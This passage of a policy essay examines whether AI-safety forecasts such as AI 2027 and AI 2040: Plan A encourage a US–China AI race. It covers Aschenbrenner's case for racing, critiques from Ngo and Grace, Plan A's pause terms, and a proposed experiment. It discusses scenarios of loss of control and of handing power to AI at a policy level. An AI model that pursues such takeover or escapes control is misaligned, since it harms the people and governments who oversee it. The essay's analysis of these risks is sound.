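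The hopeful ending could also encourage a race. In the Reboot conversation, Huang's interviewer points out that in this ending China's Communist Party gives way to pro-democracy protests and the United States controls a world government. OpenBrain can slow down in this ending because it has a small lead, and a reader could take this as a reason to build a larger lead.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a race in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI to improve very quickly and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to stay ahead of China. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument that racing would help with safety, because a healthy lead "gives us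 room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use up part of its lead on alignment research during the intelligence explosion, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is the clearest use of the intelligence explosion as an argument for racing, and neither institute produced it. It appeared about four months before Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and nine months before Forethought's public launch. Soon after publishing it, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

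His argument has several weak points. Rendall and colleagues note that he seemed to assume China wouldn't start a war to prevent an American monopoly on superintelligence, and that Washington could then pressure or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences. He feared that superintelligence would allow permanent totalitarian rule, but an American monopoly could also help an American dictator. He also relied on the US government to use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

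Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that such a race would be self-defeating. An article in Lawfare raises the further problem that knowledge leaks. If China can copy what American companies discover, hurrying brings the danger forward for everyone and gains only a short lead.

Aschenbrenner shares some of the institutes' main premises, including a fast takeoff and a large advantage for whoever controls it. The institutes draw the opposite conclusion, partly because they doubt that a few months' lead would be enough to make superintelligence safe. A critic can fairly say that their work makes his premises more familiar and respectable. But if the premises are true and the institutes keep quiet about them, they leave the public discussion to people like Aschenbrenner, who will publish anyway.

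### Racing as the default

Richard Ngo, who had criticised drafts of *AI 2040: Plan A* as a paid consultant, made a subtler objection when the scenario came out in July 2026. He thinks the AI Futures Project looks at the United States and China from such a distance that racing seems inevitable, then asks how to make AI safer given that they will race. In his view, this makes racing look like the default and restraint look naive, though he doesn't accuse the group of wanting a race. His examples are the statement that neither country trusts the other to honour the plan and the heavy emphasis on a treaty that both can fully verify.

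Ngo compares this with the attitude of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and who favoured a pre-emptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Von Neumann reasoned from an abstract model in which the superpowers couldn't coexist for long. Many ordinary obstacles kept them from war, and Ngo thinks von Neumann's reasoning made war more likely by encouraging people to expect it. The evidence of what von Neumann believed comes partly from his wife and daughter.

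The comparison with von Neumann is a good warning about abstract models, but it is somewhat unfair to the AI Futures Project, because he proposed an attack and the project proposes a treaty. The superpowers' arms agreements included inspections because the two sides didn't trust each other. Planning for distrust doesn't have to increase it, and an agreement that works between enemies will also work between countries that get along.

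Ngo's stronger point is that leaders may want to slow down simply because they fear what AI will do to their own position at home. He expects AI to cause serious domestic disruption well before superintelligence arrives. Republicans will fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats will fear the power of technology billionaires, and Chinese leaders will worry about keeping control of their population. Ngo notes that even during the Cold War, the United States could have competed much harder than it did, and that it raced hardest in space, which didn't require much change in the rest of society.

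If Ngo is right, the value of p in the illustration is higher than scenarios about rivalry suggest. There was little sign of this from the White House in autumn 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Trump's statement doesn't refute Ngo, who was predicting how leaders would respond to much more disruptive AI.

### Is "race" the wrong word?

Ngo also relies on an argument by Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their work. In a 2023 article in Time, she argued that a country can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because someone clumsier might sprint first, but if the ice breaks, they all fall in.

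In April 2026 Grace returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. Readers kept telling her that companies obviously were racing. She agreed, but said this didn't mean racing was in their interest. She imagined several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies could, without knowing whether the horses contained treasure or soldiers, and said that seeing other cities do this was a poor reason to join them.

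Some readers thought the Trojan horse analogy left out the hardest part, which is that if a rival's horse is full of soldiers, they won't stop at the rival's walls. One reader suggested picturing everyone in the same city, pulling horses into different districts. Another concluded that the only options are to compete as hard as possible or find a way to stop the whole competition.

These readers are right that holding back when the rival does not offers no safety, which is why it has a value of 0 in the illustration. But Grace's argument still holds, because racing is a bad choice if it adds to the danger and there is a reasonable chance that the rival will stop. Calling the situation a race makes the second condition easy to overlook, since people don't expect runners to stop partway through a race.

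### What the institutes say they want

Since its first scenario, the AI Futures Project has denied wanting to encourage a race. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that *AI 2027* is not "a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they say that some people mix prediction and recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and add, "we emphatically are not doing this".

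SE Gyges, a critic of the scenario, was not reassured by Kokotajlo's decision to leave OpenAI over safety. Gyges argued that leaving proved Kokotajlo disagreed with the company about something important, but that he might still share most of its other assumptions. Gyges thought most of the scenario's shaky assumptions would be worth at least a hundred billion dollars to OpenAI if they were true. That explains how a sincere warning could also serve as a pitch to investors, though it doesn't make the assumptions false.

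Huang also cared more about the effect than the intention. She called the attempt to predict AI accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", because readers who knew little about AI would come away thinking the story was basically inevitable. According to Reboot, Kokotajlo told her that the group didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. He said recommendations would come later and make more sense once people understood where events were heading. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence in private.

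Huang thought he had underrated his influence and should have published the forecast and the recommendations together. Her criticism is fair. The recommendations came out 15 months after the forecast, and until then readers who wanted to know what the group thought governments should do had only the forecast's two endings, neither of which the group recommended.

### The terms of Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is presented in its launch post as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

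Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo explained the plan to 80,000 Hours. It has four principles:

1. **Buy time.** Countries don't allow an intelligence explosion. AI research continues, but at a more normal pace.
2. **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research computing clusters. Customers' conversations stay private.
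3. **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group has a monopoly.
4. **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.

The fourth principle deals with a serious problem for any pause, which is that companies would keep adding chips. If the deal then collapsed, they could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Destroying the new data centres would return everyone to roughly where they started, but it would be extremely expensive, and each government would have to believe that the other would do it.

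The deal starts with the United States and China and eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. Kokotajlo's group considers this feasible because about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. It estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips wouldn't keep up with the open ones.

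AI development then pauses in the mid-2030s, once systems outperform top human experts, and the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. Kokotajlo's group gives this plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

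Kokotajlo has also moved towards part of Ngo's position. In the interview, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that much of China's progress builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If that's true, holding back alone is less dangerous than the 0 in the illustration, and a country can take the risk of going first.

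In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues went further and called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development. They wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Aschenbrenner had treated China as a reason to hurry, but they saw it as a reason to wait, because if an American company trained an SAR soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

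Forethought is less open to this criticism because it hasn't published a dramatic story about a race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats the advantage an early leader might gain as a reason for an early power-sharing deal between the United States and China. In 2026 MacAskill proposed a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues list his proposal, along with *AI 2040*, among calls for international restrictions. They also cite *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* repeatedly in their case against racing, so at least some scholars have used the institutes' work as its writers intended.

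### Does the message get through?

Ngo thinks *AI 2040* still proposes too little restraint. He calls it an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation. This form lets the writers show how the parts of a good future might fit together, but readers can't easily tell which events the writers want, which they merely accept and which they included to be realistic.

Speed is one example. The scenario's economy grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and countries later limit growth to one doubling a year, which would make an economy 32 times as large after five years. Only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The scenario describes "five centuries in five years" of progress, and Ngo doubts that even people who want faster AI development would want that. He worries that a safety group has now endorsed faster change than almost anyone else, making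 slower change look politically impossible.

The other example is the handover of power to AI. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people start to trust AI in 2039, and humanity hands over control in 2040. Ngo thinks this is far too abrupt for ordinary people to understand and agree to. The writers could answer that nothing slower seemed feasible, but he says the format hides whether they believe that.

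Some of this is unfair to the full text. Countries can extend the pause, so 2040 isn't a deadline. The scenario also includes a more restrictive alternative, Plan S, which one of the scenario's writers said in a discussion of the launch "might even be better than Plan A". But readers have to get well past the title to learn this. Ngo had advised the group to remove all dates after the deal begins, since nobody can predict how fast alignment research will go or what citizens will vote for. Putting 2040 in the title made it likely that many people would remember the plan as a proposal to hand power to AI by that year.

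The group's other titles have the same weakness. The date in *AI 2027* misled some readers, and the group had to add a note about it. The full title of the November 2026 update ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Someone who reads only that title sees the prediction but nothing about the pause, which is the part that might persuade them to stop racing.

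Plain titles would lose some readers. *AI 2027* reached millions of people, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and a report called "Scenarios for automated AI research" probably wouldn't have. The group could keep the drama and still put its recommendation first, with a headline such as "Pause AI now, before it automates its own research", which is just as urgent as the one it used.

### What has driven the race so far?

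Americans were talking about an AI race with China long before either institute existed. Transformer traces the fear to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, warned officials from American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

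The best evidence for the critics comes from the Biden administration. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the view spread among American policymakers that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The institutes study very similar ideas. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded two of the centres that shaped the administration's thinking, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported this, so Transformer had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

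Ideas about a sudden takeoff can therefore shape how a government sees a rival. But the administration adopted these ideas before *AI 2027* came out, and they led mainly to restrictions on chip exports to China. The restrictions are meant to slow China down, although they may also convince China that a race is under way.

The Trump administration's views weaken the critics' case. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Both wanted to beat China, though Krishnan did not believe the institutes' central premise. Sacks justified dropping Biden's rules by pointing to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025)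 reports that Senator Ted Cruz argued for "innovation" over "European-style regulations" when he announced a hearing in 2025 on winning the AI race. These are familiar arguments about trade and regulation, and they don't depend on an intelligence explosion.

Company leaders also have strong commercial reasons to talk about China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the administration's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for policies ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules. Anthropic has cited competition with China to argue for stricter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has cited it to argue for looser ones. When companies use the same fear to defend opposite policies, each of which suits their own business, they probably didn't choose their positions because of that fear. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in 2024 that China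 hawks were manufacturing an AI arms race, and Rendall and colleagues cite him among writers who trace much of the lobbying to the technology industry.

Profit would keep AI companies racing even if nobody mentioned China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He thinks the real race is between companies, most of them American. The Chinese government's main AI plan doesn't mention superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national project would need. American companies, meanwhile, compete for customers, investors and staff.

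Talk of a race has probably done some harm in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is an example of the second route, caused by an official American document. *AI 2027* may have had less effect there. At least one mainstream Chinese article about it omitted everything to do with China from its timeline.

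None of the officials and executives in Transformer's account cites either institute as a reason to race, and no known decision to speed up AI followed from Vice President Vance's reading of *AI 2027*. Money, national rivalry and lobbying were already driving the race, and the institutes have probably added little to it. Their influence could be greater if officials suddenly face an AI that improves itself and the best-known story about that situation has a Chinese rival two months behind.

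### How to test it

Researchers could measure much of this by randomly assigning people to read the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, both endings, a summary of Plan A or an unrelated article about AI. They could then ask how likely people think China is to hold back, how much the winner would gain and how likely a race is to end in loss of control, since these quantities determine the result in the illustration. They should also ask whether people support a pause or more spending on AI, and ask again a month later, since the effect of a good story may fade. Giving two groups the same text under different titles would test Ngo's complaint about headlines.

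Such a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in support for a pause from 50 to 55 per cent. Officials matter more than the public here, but few would take part. With 100 officials in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The study would also need Chinese participants, because a scenario that makes Americans more cautious could still make Chinese readers expect the United States to race.

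An experiment like this would measure opinions, and people may act differently when a real budget is at stake. To study decisions, historians will eventually need memos and board papers that show what officials and executives were reading when they chose to speed up. The AI Futures Project could start much sooner by asking players in its tabletop exercises, before and after the game, how likely the other side is to hold back. If their estimates usually fell, the group would know that the exercises were leading players to expect a race, and it could change the exercises.
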